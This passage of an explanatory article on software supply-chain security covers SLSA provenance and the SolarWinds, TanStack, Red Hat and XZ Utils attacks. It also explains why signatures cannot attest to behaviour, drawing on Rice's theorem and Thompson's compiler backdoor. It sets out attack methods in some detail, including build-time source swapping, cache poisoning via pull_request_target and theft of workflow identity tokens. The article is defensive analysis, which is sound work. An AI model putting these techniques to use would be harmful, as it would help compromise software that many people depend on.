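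*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google starts more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) on Borg each week, so the checks have to be automatic. It recommends that other companies first allow only programs signed by a trusted build system, and later require more attestations, such as from a vulnerability scanner and the testing team. If an attacker takes over the scanner, the program still needs the other signatures.

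They also claim that the process "keeps defective, vulnerable, and unauthorized code out" of production. This is reasonable for unauthorized code if the signing keys are safe, but too strong for defective code. An attestation from the testing team shows that someone with the team's key signed it, but the team's tests could still have missed the monitor's false alarm. Neither document reports how many bad deployments the check has stopped.

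Kubernetes, a popular open-source system for running containers, doesn't verify who built or signed a program before running it, according to Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ Closing the Supply Chain Gap in Kubernetes*. Companies that use Kubernetes have to add this check themselves. Block, a payments company, wrote a plugin that verifies signatures and attestations before a program enters a cluster.

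### Verification summaries

The monitor may contain dozens of libraries, each with its own provenance. Most customers won't want to examine all of it, and the company may not want to publish every detail of its build process. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, which someone the customer trusts signs after doing the checks. The summary records which artifact the verifier checked, against which policy, whether it passed, and which SLSA levels it met. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* documents Macaron, a tool that issues these summaries.

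The customer must still verify the signature on the summary, match the digest to her file, and confirm that she trusts the verifier and that the result and level are good enough. She must also compare the package address in the summary with the one she asked for. Otherwise the thief could publish a package called `evil-package`, built openly from his own repository, and get a genuine summary for it. He could then break into the registry and replace the monitor's file and summary with his own. The signature and digest would be valid, so she could detect the swap only by checking the address.

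Summaries can also cover source code. In an example policy, SLSA (2025) combines a summary for one commit with the provenance of a build. A customer who requires both can check how the company accepted the commit and how the platform built it. If she also required two-party review for every commit, her policy would reject version 2.4.1, because nobody approved the thief's commit B. It would accept version 2.4, which raises a false alarm every night, because Dana and Omar both agreed to that change.

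A customer who relies on a verifier's summary makes one large decision to trust the verifier instead of many smaller ones. The summary doesn't protect her if an attacker or a dishonest employee controls the verifier.

### What SLSA does not cover

SLSA lists three limits of its own. The first is that a SLSA level doesn't show whether the developers followed secure coding practices. The monitor could store its passwords in plain text and still meet Build level 3.

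The second is a producer who means harm. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, a malicious program that its makers offered as anti-spyware. If they had built it on a level 3 platform, its provenance would still have been accurate. For open-source software, provenance might at least help people find the malicious code, because a builder tied to a public repository requires the producer to publish that code. SLSA has no solution for closed-source software.

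The third is trust in dependencies. An artifact's Build level applies only to its own build, so the monitor can meet level 3 while a library inside it has no provenance. SLSA rates each artifact separately so that everyone can improve at once. If every dependency had to reach level 3 first, the monitor's developers would have to wait for the library's developers, who might be waiting for their compiler's developers. A customer can check the dependencies one by one, but she has to stop somewhere, because each compiler was itself built with an earlier one. A verification summary can at least give her a count of the dependencies at each level.

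The working draft of SLSA's *Tracks* describes a proposed Dependency Track, which would grade how an organization takes in outside packages. At the first level, the organization keeps an inventory of them. At the second, packages come in by a controlled route that verifies their identity. At the third, nobody can bypass that route, and a hostile package can't tamper with the records about itself or other packages.

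## How did SolarWinds ship a signed backdoor?

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. In the spring of 2020 it released several Orion updates that contained a backdoor, hidden code that can give an intruder remote access to a computer. SolarWinds signed these updates with its own key in the usual way. The intruders controlled a machine that built Orion and could swap one source file while a build was running, so they didn't need to steal the key or change the source repository.

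### From break-in to discovery

Investigators have moved their estimate of the break-in date earlier as they found older traces. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gave September 2019 as the earliest suspicious activity then known, and the news site Krebs on Security (2021) gave the exact day as September 4. About four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had been studying the company's development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. They were therefore inside by January 2019, a date that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also gives in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). SolarWinds doesn't know how they first got in. The three explanations it considers most likely are an unknown flaw in another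 company's product, password guessing, and tricking an employee.

In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. Microsoft found that they had added empty classes, which are code containers with nothing in them. The classes did no harm, but they were already a sign of tampering, because the finished program contained classes that SolarWinds' developers had never written.

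The intruders then prepared the real attack using two programs, which investigators later named SUNSPOT and SUNBURST. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server and inserted SUNBURST, the backdoor, into Orion. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, reported in its analysis *SUNSPOT* that the copy of the program it examined had a build time of February 20, 2020. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June, according to GAO. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

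SolarWinds now believes that two customer support cases may have been related to the SUNBURST backdoor. Both came before anyone had told the company about it. SolarWinds investigated the first case with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second case came in November 2020, and SolarWinds didn't find the backdoor then either.

That month the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, and FireEye published its first analysis the next day.

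### How SUNSPOT changed the build

SolarWinds built Orion with MsBuild, a Microsoft tool that runs the compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. SUNSPOT started whenever the build server started. CrowdStrike's analysis describes what it did next:

1. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked for a running copy of MsBuild.
2. When it found one, it checked whether that copy was building Orion.
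3. If so, it compared the digest of one Orion source file with the digest it expected, and checked its own replacement file in the same way.
4. If both digests matched, it saved a copy of the original and put the replacement in its place, under the same name, before the compiler read it.
5. When the build ended, it restored the original file and deleted the saved copy.

The digest checks protected the intruders from failed builds. If a SolarWinds developer had edited the file that SUNSPOT replaced, a replacement based on the old version might have been incompatible with the rest of Orion and broken the build, and someone would have investigated. The check would have made SUNSPOT leave that build alone. The intruders therefore had to know what the file currently contained. They probably did, because SolarWinds found that they had created and moved files that it believes held Orion's source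 code.

The intruders also switched off compiler warnings, which flag questionable code, around their own lines so that no unfamiliar warnings would appear in the build log. They appear to have given themselves a way to signal SUNSPOT to finish its current work and quit. Stopping it halfway through a swap could have left the source files in a state that broke the build.

### Two weeks of normal behavior

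SUNBURST loaded on a customer's server as part of Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* explains that it ran in parallel with the genuine code, so Orion kept working normally. The intruders also wrapped the line that started SUNBURST in code that ignored errors, so a failure there wouldn't have stopped Orion.

SUNBURST then stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the intruders' servers and fetching commands. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), who analyzed it for FireEye, list commands for tasks such as transferring and running files, rebooting the machine and disabling system services. Malpedia's malware encyclopedia entry, *SUNBURST*, adds that the intruders disguised its traffic with their servers as Orion's own communications.

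A careful customer might install the update on a spare server on Monday, watch it until Friday and then install it everywhere. If SUNBURST waits the full two weeks, the customer sees the software doing ordinary network monitoring, but this is evidence only about the first five days. An automated test suite that finishes in an hour covers even less time.

A month-long test might not have helped much. Once loaded, SUNBURST also ran what Microsoft calls an extensive list of checks, and it could remain inactive on a machine that failed them. If the customer had kept her test server off the internet, a sensible precaution with untested software, SUNBURST could never have received a command. Even if the server was connected and passed every check, the intruders still had to decide that this customer was worth pursuing.

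SolarWinds' records show that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access. From a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up internet addresses), SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. GAO repeats both figures as the company's estimates, and cites a National Security Council official who counted nine federal agencies among the victims. By those figures, the intruders hacked under 1% of the customers who may have received the backdoor. The same signed file behaved differently for different customers, partly because of choices the intruders made after SolarWinds had shipped it.

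### What people could see at each gate

Source review would not have caught the backdoor because, according to SolarWinds, the intruders didn't modify its source repository. Anyone who reviewed the file there, before or after the attack, would have read the genuine code and could correctly have approved it. Checking the file on the build server after a build wouldn't have helped either, because SUNSPOT had restored the original. More reviewers or stricter approval rules would have made no difference, because the intruders never proposed a change.

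The build log would have accurately shown an ordinary successful build, with no compiler warnings about the backdoor. But the intruders had turned those warnings off, so their absence was not evidence that the code was clean. The replacement file also had the same name as the original, so a list of compiled files would have looked the same as usual.

Microsoft concluded that the intruders probably inserted their code before the final stages of the build, which include signing. SolarWinds then signed the file its build process had produced, as it did for every release. The signature correctly showed that SolarWinds had signed exactly those bytes. It also helped the intruders because, according to Microsoft, it made the file less conspicuous and better able to run privileged actions.

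A customer who checked the update would have found a genuine SolarWinds certificate and an unaltered file. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation State Cyber Attacks* (2020) warned that the attack misled organizations into believing that Orion was behaving as expected. After the discovery, ReversingLabs, a security company, found that the signing time matched the contents of the update package and that the libraries around the backdoored one had been compiled at the same time. These details fit a normal, complete build, but they couldn't show whether the intruders had tampered with the source repository or the build machine.

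SolarWinds later overstated what comparing file digests can show. *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), its white paper about its new build system, advises customers to compare a file's digest with the one the vendor publishes, and says that if they match, "you can feel confident running it." But every genuine copy of the backdoored Orion update would have passed this check. The comparison detects changes made after the vendor computes the digest, and SUNSPOT made its change before the file was finished.

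### Would higher SLSA levels have stopped it?

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks that it claims "could have been prevented by SLSA's framework." In the entry itself, it claims only that higher Build levels would make it "more difficult" for an attacker to forge provenance and to gain persistence, which means staying on the build platform from one build to the next. Persistence matters much more than forgery for this attack.

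If SolarWinds' build platform had signed provenance for every Orion release, as Build level 2 requires, SUNSPOT could still have inserted the backdoor without forging any of it. The platform would have recorded the usual repository, build process and commit, along with the digest of the backdoored file, and a customer's checks would all have passed. The provenance could even have slowed an investigation because, unlike the record for version 2.4.1 of the monitor, it would have led investigators to a commit with nothing wrong in it.

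Level 3 would have made the attack much harder. SUNSPOT depended on a build server that kept its files between builds and relaunched SUNSPOT after every restart. At level 3, each build gets a fresh environment, so an implant in one build would have disappeared when that build ended. To get it into later builds, the intruders would have had to corrupt the template for those environments or take over the platform that creates them.

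It is hard to judge whether they could have done so. They worked for an intelligence service and had spent months inside the company with stolen credentials, whereas level 3 is mainly meant to stop ordinary attackers. If SolarWinds had run the level 3 platform itself, some of those credentials might have worked there too. An early draft of SLSA required platforms to control and log access to their infrastructure. Version 1.2 has guidelines for assessing platforms but mentions those requirements only as possible material for a future track.

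Level 3 reduces the chance that an implant gets into the build. If the intruders had succeeded anyway, nothing that level 3 requires would have revealed the backdoor, because none of its rules involve checking that the finished program corresponds to its source. To detect the backdoor, someone would have to compare the output with something the intruders hadn't touched, such as a second build of the same source on an independent platform.

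SLSA's early draft required reproducible builds at its highest level, which would have made such comparisons possible. Reproducible builds are optional in version 1.2, partly because of the burden on companies with private source code, such as SolarWinds. They would have to show that code to several outside organizations or run several independent build systems of their own, which SLSA calls "likely prohibitively expensive."

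### How SolarWinds rebuilt its build process

SolarWinds chose to run several build systems of its own, but its first new check came sooner, with an Orion release on January 25, 2021, about six weeks after it learned of the attack. The company traced each compiled file back to its source files and compared their hashes with those of the files in its repository. This check would probably have exposed SUNSPOT, which gave the compiler a different source file from the one in the repository. An intruder who knew about the check might try to falsify the hashes too, so the comparison works best on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

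By the spring, SolarWinds was building its software in three environments and comparing the results. Each environment had its own user credentials, so a password stolen from one wouldn't work in the others. An intruder would have to insert the same backdoor in all three to get it past the comparison.

The company then developed a permanent replacement, released the first products built with it in July and October 2021, and announced it to the press in June 2022. According to SolarWinds, developers use a standard pipeline, and a separate validation pipeline repeats each build. The validation pipeline has no internet connection, and almost nobody can access it. Both pipelines sign a record of every build step and store it in a shared database, where staff can check whether a commit produced the same artifact in both. The system also creates build environments on demand and destroys them after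 each task, so an implant like SUNSPOT would have no permanent place to run.

SolarWinds considered GitHub Actions and CircleCI but rejected both because developers define everything that happens during a build in files they keep in the source repository. A dishonest developer could therefore remove a security check by editing a file. With more than 500 engineers, the company didn't want to rely on all of them being honest. Its own rule is that developers control what they build but not how the company validates it.

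Comparing two builds to detect tampering is hard because untampered builds can also differ. If each build writes its start time into the finished file, for example, two builds started a minute apart will have different digests. For Java programs, SolarWinds could use an option that leaves out such details. But it shipped one Java product, Database Performance Analyzer, as a Windows installer, which it couldn't build identically twice. It compared the Java libraries inside the installer instead, reasoning that they contain all the code that runs. That comparison wouldn't cover anything an intruder added to the installer itself.

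According to the white paper, Microsoft was still working on making builds fully identical for products built with MsBuild, which include Orion. So the product the intruders had attacked was among those for which the new comparison was least complete.

The later pipelines may also be less independent than the earlier environments. In the spring of 2021, SolarWinds said that its three environments differed and that an intruder would have to adapt his attack to each. The later pipelines are copies of one system based on the open-source tool Tekton. SLSA warns that if every copy has the same flaw, and an attacker can trigger it just by requesting a build, he can corrupt them all at once. Cutting the validation pipeline off from the internet makes it harder to reach, but it still receives its build jobs from outside.

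In an undated post, SolarWinds reported that it had met many requirements for the highest level in the early draft of SLSA, but that gaps remained and some products were further along than others. None of its accounts describes a test of the new system against an implant like SUNSPOT.

Comparing the two pipelines' output can show only that they built the same program from the same source. If an intruder gets a malicious line into the repository, both pipelines will compile it and their digests will match. SolarWinds relies on other measures to catch malicious source code, including automated analysis of the code in every pull request. It downloads outside libraries only from a store it runs itself, and checks that nobody has changed a library's code without changing its version number.

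## How can a malicious package carry valid provenance?

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. The packages came from a job running TanStack's own release workflow, and their provenance passed verification. Developers who used the TanStack libraries had both a signature and provenance to check, whereas SolarWinds' customers six years earlier had only a signature.

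The attackers got in by opening a pull request that nobody approved or merged. They didn't steal an npm password, and they had no permission to change TanStack's repository.

### From a pull request to a release

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack published the same day. It describes three weaknesses, and the attack needed all of them.

One was in a workflow that measured how each pull request would change the size of the libraries. Anyone can copy a public repository into a fork (a copy under their own account) and propose a change from there. Because the code may come from a stranger, GitHub normally runs workflows on these pull requests without secrets and can make a newcomer wait for a maintainer's approval. The `pull_request_target` trigger, meant for jobs such as labeling pull requests, instead runs a workflow immediately, with the privileges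 of the receiving repository. This is safe if the workflow never runs the stranger's code, but TanStack's workflow had to build that code to measure it. GitHub (2026) describes the trigger as one of the most commonly misused in GitHub Actions.

The workflow's author had seen the danger and put the stranger's code in a separate job with read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't cover the cache, where jobs save downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. The second weakness was that the release workflow used the same cache. The attackers' code saved altered files there under the label that the release workflow would look for. In 2024 an attacker used the same combination of weaknesses against Ultralytics, a Python package, to publish two versions with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026)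 summarizes discussions in which developers said that many organizations still don't know their workflows share a cache.

Two minutes after the job saved the altered files, the attackers removed all changes from their pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the files stayed in the cache.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated pull requests. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the cache and ran the attackers' code. The last weakness was that this code could reach the workflow's identity token. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package without a password if the job's token from GitHub names the right repository and workflow. The attackers' code took the token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to upload packages straight to npm.

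TanStack's tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. The tests were the only check that failed because of the malicious code, but the failure made no difference because the code could publish without that step.

The attackers also listed `claude` as the author of their commit, with an invented GitHub address. Linsley notes that this was not Anthropic's AI model. Git doesn't verify author names, so the name isn't evidence that the attackers did or didn't use an AI agent.

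### What the provenance recorded

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, includes part of the provenance for one malicious package. It lists the builder as GitHub Actions on GitHub's own machines, the repository as `TanStack/router`, the branch as `main` and the workflow as `release.yml`. A customer who made all six checks described earlier for the monitor would have found nothing wrong.

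According to Kurmi, the malware contained code to write provenance statements. It presented the stolen token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and got a genuine certificate with the release workflow's identity. GitHub and Fulcio had therefore attested to which job was running, but the attackers' code supplied the package and could also supply the provenance statement about it.

The token showed that whoever uploaded the packages was running inside a `release.yml` job on the main branch, but not that the steps in `release.yml` had produced them. Many accounts therefore go too far in saying that TanStack's pipeline built the packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, says only that the attackers didn't modify the publishing workflow.

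An investigator who followed the provenance back to the source would have found the maintainer's merges, including a CSS fix. The reviewed code contained nothing malicious, as at SolarWinds.

The package itself looked much more suspicious. Kurmi compared a malicious version of one package with a clean one and found that it had grown from 101 files to 124, and its download from 190 KB to 905 KB. Most of the difference was a single file that had 2.3 million characters on one line and wasn't in the package's own list of files to publish. But a customer could not have learned from the provenance how large the package should be.

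Accounts differ on which token the attackers used to publish. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports that they used a stolen GitHub OAuth token. Endor Labs says the attackers' own commit triggered a workflow run, which then requested a publishing token from npm. Linsley's account fits the evidence better, because npm's record names GitHub Actions as the publisher of the malicious versions and the provenance points to a run that began with a maintainer's merge. The attackers may well have stolen an OAuth token too, since SafeDep found one that they had posted publicly, but that doesn't show they published with it.

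### The worm and its discovery

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It searched the computer for credentials, including cloud passwords, SSH keys and tokens for GitHub and npm, and published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. Security companies call the worm Mini Shai-Hulud. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a report for the security training institute SANS, counts roughly 170 infected packages on npm and PyPI, the Python registry, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. He also cites a report that the worm had a one-in-six chance of wiping files on computers with Israeli or Iranian settings, so two people could install the same signed package and see different results.

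Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Linsley says detection took 20 minutes, but in his timeline the first public report came at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. Appwrite reports that Socket, a package-scanning company, claims its AI scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes. These discoveries came from examining the packages' contents.

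Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the workflow would have published cleaner-looking packages, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

SLSA suggests an alert for any package that appears during a failed workflow run. Such an alert could have shortened the exposure by only about half an hour, because the public report came that soon after the first upload. SLSA's argument that it could have saved hours therefore seems too optimistic. The longer delay came after the report, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove most of the malicious versions, and people could still install them in the meantime. The alert also wouldn't have gone off if a more careful attacker had avoided breaking the tests.

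### Level 2 or level 3?

Kurmi reported that the malicious packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build level 3, the highest Build level in the standard. Hartman repeated this a week later, as did SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages*.

SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was too low. The provenance that npm produces by default meets only level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds. The maintainers said the attack violated three of level 3's isolation rules: those on caches, access to signing secrets, and anything left behind by an earlier build.

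SLSA is right that TanStack didn't have level 3 protection. A valid signature can't establish the level, because the level depends on how the build platform works, and a provenance record has no field for it. By assuming level 3, the reports made the attack look like evidence against that level of protection.

SLSA's narrower claim, that level 3 isolation would have blocked this route, is also correct. If the release workflow had been unable to read anything the pull request's job saved, the attackers' code would not have entered the release.

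But level 3 would have helped less if the attackers had put the same code in an outside library that TanStack's build downloads. An isolated build would still have run the code. The code couldn't have reached the signing key, but it could have added the malicious file to the package before the platform signed the provenance. The malicious package would then have had genuine level 3 provenance. SLSA acknowledges in its reply that isolation doesn't ensure that the source code or the build's configuration is benign.

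Level 3 also doesn't restrict who may upload to npm. An attacker who obtains a publishing token but can't access the signing key can upload a package without provenance, and customers who don't check for provenance will install it.

On GitHub, a project must build with a shared workflow instead of writing its own to reach SLSA level 3. Individual developers then no longer control the build, but according to SLSA, customers have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

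So Kurmi and Hartman got the level wrong, but their practical conclusion was sound. Kurmi wrote that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. Hartman told readers to stop treating provenance as sufficient, pin the exact versions they install, and compare the hashes with those of known-good copies. A project that had pinned its TanStack versions before May 11 would not have installed the malicious ones.

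### Changes after the attack

TanStack removed the dangerous trigger and turned off its caches. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about the trigger for years. TanStack also planned to scan its workflows automatically and require designated owners for workflow changes.

GitHub, which owns npm, changed several defaults. Since June 2026, its standard tool for fetching code has not fetched a stranger's code in commonly exploited workflows unless the project opts out. Workflows with less trusted triggers can also no longer write to the shared cache, according to GitHub's summary of the changes. Either change would have stopped the attack on TanStack.

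GitHub's summary includes an option called staged publishing, in which npm holds each new version until a person approves it with a second authentication factor. The build can still reach the identity token under all the changes in the summary, but with staged publishing the token alone is not enough to release a package. This would have stopped the malicious uploads from going straight to users. However, a maintainer who has just merged two changes expects a release and might approve it without opening the package.

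GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits until a release is three days old before suggesting it, except for security fixes. That wait is long enough to avoid an attack like the one on TanStack, which researchers found within the hour. It would not have protected customers of SolarWinds' Orion software, because the backdoor there went unnoticed for months.

### Red Hat's throwaway branches

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, malware from the same family appeared in 32 npm packages from Red Hat, a Linux company. The packages were parts of the web interface for Red Hat's cloud console. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) traces the attack to a malicious extension for VS Code, a code editor. The extension compromised a GitHub account, which the attackers used to push unauthorized commits to Red Hat's repositories.

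The thief in the monitor example tried the same trick with Dana's account. The attackers pushed to short-lived branches that contained a counterfeit release workflow, according to BoostSecurity. They didn't touch the protected `main` branch. Wiz's *Miasma* shows part of the workflow, which ran on a push to any branch, requested an identity token and published the malicious packages with valid provenance. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that the commits had no parent, so they weren't connected to the project's reviewed history.

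The attackers used Red Hat's own repository, build platform and publishing identity, but they wrote the instructions that the platform followed. Some accounts suggest instead that they used Red Hat's normal release process. Microsoft (2026) describes the "legitimate" publishing workflow, and getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised* reports that the attackers triggered the existing pipeline. Wiz's account is more convincing because it shows the workflow the attackers added.

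TanStack's malicious packages would have passed all six checks, but Red Hat's should have failed one, because accurate provenance would have shown a throwaway branch instead of `main`. A customer who required `main` could have rejected Red Hat's packages, though npm evidently didn't require it. Red Hat could also have stopped the attack earlier by requiring publishing to go through a protected environment restricted to `main`.

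Other warning signs were that the attackers published all 32 packages within three hours and that each had gained a script that ran during installation. getcommit.dev argues that monitoring for such changes would have caught the attack. It had an interest in saying so because it was building that kind of monitoring, but the signs it lists are real and would have been easy to check automatically.

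Red Hat found no released products that contained the malicious versions. It hadn't released its cloud console while they were available, and its publication process removes installation scripts anyway.

In late August 2026, according to the security blog The CyberSec Guru, an attacker abused the publishing workflow of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, a code generator on npm, to publish malicious releases. Those releases also had valid provenance.

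### A trusted maintainer at XZ Utils

At TanStack and Red Hat, outsiders got hold of an identity that npm trusted, but the person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils in 2024 was already a trusted maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and the maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had permission to change its code and release new versions. In a statement on Openwall (2024), a security mailing list, the project's original maintainer confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which both contained the backdoor. The archives had no SLSA provenance, but they were signed by someone entitled to sign them.

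The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor in the XZ library after noticing that remote logins on test versions of Debian Linux were using a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). With the new version of the library installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to code that took over part of the login check, probably to let an intruder in.

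Most of the malicious code in XZ was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression program needs damaged files to test how it handles errors, so a file with "corrupt" in its name didn't look out of place. The instruction that extracted the code and added it to the build was only in the release archives, so building XZ from the repository would not have activated it.

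Provenance could have helped a little here. If Linux distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted platform built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the missing instruction in the repository as well, where other people might have noticed it. But he had permission to commit, so he could have done that. The resulting archive would then have had accurate provenance and still contained the backdoor.

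A mandatory second reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the malicious code, though not a very good one, because people can't read compressed test data the way they read source code. But Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used those files, so a reviewer could have asked what they were for.

The backdoor entered the library only during certain Linux package builds, and it stayed inactive if someone started the login server in an ordinary terminal or with some debugging tools. Freund suspected that this was meant to make it harder to investigate. Version 5.6.1 included changes to work around the errors that could have exposed it. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions by the time he found the backdoor, and most of those that had were pre-releases.

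### The four cases compared

| Case | Where the malicious code entered | What passed | What could have caught it | What did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build server, while it was compiling Orion | Source repository checks and the company's signature | Comparison with an independent build | FireEye, after it found an intruder in its own systems |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Test files in the repository, plus an instruction found only in the release archives | The maintainer's signature | Comparison of the archives with the repository, or a reviewer who asked what the test files were for | A developer looking into slow logins |
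| TanStack, May 2026 | A cache that the release workflow shared with a stranger's pull request | npm's publishing check and all six provenance checks, though the tests failed | Separate caches, or inspection of each package before release | Outside researchers who examined the packages |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Throwaway branches, through a compromised account | npm's publishing check and the provenance signature | A rule that only `main` can publish, or a customer's check of the branch | Unclear: it became public the same day, but Red Hat doesn't name who noticed first |

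## Why can a signature not attest behavior?

In all four attacks, people installed malware that had a valid signature. Better protection for keys and build machines would have stopped some of these attacks, but a signature still wouldn't have been evidence of what a program does, because signing doesn't involve checking that. A company can run an automatic check before it signs, but no such check can determine the behavior of every program. A program's behavior also depends on things outside the signed file.

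### Harmless and harmful files get the same treatment

Unlike version 2.4 of the monitor, version 2.4.1 contains the thief's line, which sends him a list of servers. The signing service does the same arithmetic on both digests, and both signatures are valid. A customer therefore can't tell which version is safe by checking the signatures.

Apple's *Code Signing Services* describes signing only as a way to certify that an app "was created by you" and to let the computer detect any later change.

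Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had signed other criminals' malware for money since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded malware to a website, and Fox Tempest signed it with certificates from Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. One customer, a ransomware group, had Fox Tempest sign fake Microsoft Teams installers that opened a backdoor. Stricter identity checks might have kept Fox Tempest out, but they don't examine the files an applicant later signs.

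*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) makes the same argument about remote attestation, a related technique in which one computer proves to another which program it is running. A chip certifies the startup software, each layer of software certifies the next, and the operating system signs a digest of the program. The second computer compares this digest with a list of approved programs. The second computer's owner wants to know whether the program obeys some security policy, but the digest shows only which file is running, so she has to trust the vendor that the program obeys the policy. The paper concludes that cryptography is "good at certifying entities" but "not suitable for certifying behavior."

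Somebody could examine a file thoroughly and then approve its digest. A matching digest would then be evidence about the file's behavior, as strong as the examination was. This can work for cash machines, where one company controls all the software. But on ordinary computers, as Haldar and colleagues point out, people install different subsets of the available patches. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 versions of one program, and twenty allow more than a million.

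They propose that a trusted virtual machine (a program that runs other programs under its control) check particular properties and sign the results. For example, it could confirm that a program reaches the network only through a restricted interface. The check would be the reason to believe the claim, since the signature would show only who made it.

### Rice's theorem

Ideally, the company would run a perfect leak detector before signing. It would correctly determine whether any given program could ever send out secret data.

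In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behavior for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the source code contains the word `password`, which a simple search can determine.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the algorithm to the program's own code. The program would then run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

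Now suppose that somebody did build the leak detector, and we want to know whether some program A stops on a certain input. We write a new program, T, with two steps:

1. Run A on that input in a simulator that has no access to files or the network.
2. Send the computer's password file to an outside address.

If A stops, T goes on to step 2 and leaks the passwords. If A runs forever, T never gets to step 2 and leaks nothing. We could therefore find out whether A stops by giving T to the detector, without running T. This would work for any A and any input, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

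For example, suppose A checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that no such number exists, and for centuries mathematicians couldn't prove it. If he was right, A never stops and T is harmless. T would be perhaps a dozen lines long, but classifying it correctly would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

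The argument doesn't depend on the leak in step 2. If T deleted files there instead, the same reasoning would rule out a perfect detector of programs that delete files.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but it still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. Anyone reading a program that only prints "hello" can see that it leaks nothing, and people have written formal proofs about much larger programs.

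A checker can also accept only the programs it can prove safe. It will then never accept a leaking program, but it will reject some harmless ones. For example, rejecting every program that both reads a password and opens a network connection would block many password-stealing programs, but it would also block the company's own deployment job, which needs a password to log in to the production machines. Other checkers, such as virus scanners, accept some harmful programs to avoid blocking too many good ones.

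The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. In principle, a checker could therefore run a program on a given input until it either stops or returns to an exact earlier state, after which it must repeat itself forever. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

Even a successful proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Suppose the company proves that the monitor reports any server that stays silent for five seconds. Version 2.4 has this property, so it wakes an engineer every night when the backup keeps a server silent for that long.

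### A compiler that adds its own backdoor

A proof about the monitor's source code also doesn't cover what the compiler does to that code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code.

He used a C compiler that was itself written in C, so programmers compiled each new version with the previous one. This means information can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson's harmless example is `\v`, the code for the vertical tab character. A programmer first writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11 and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the compiled compiler already contains the number and will put it into every later version.

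The attack passes on a backdoor in the same way:

1. Thompson changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
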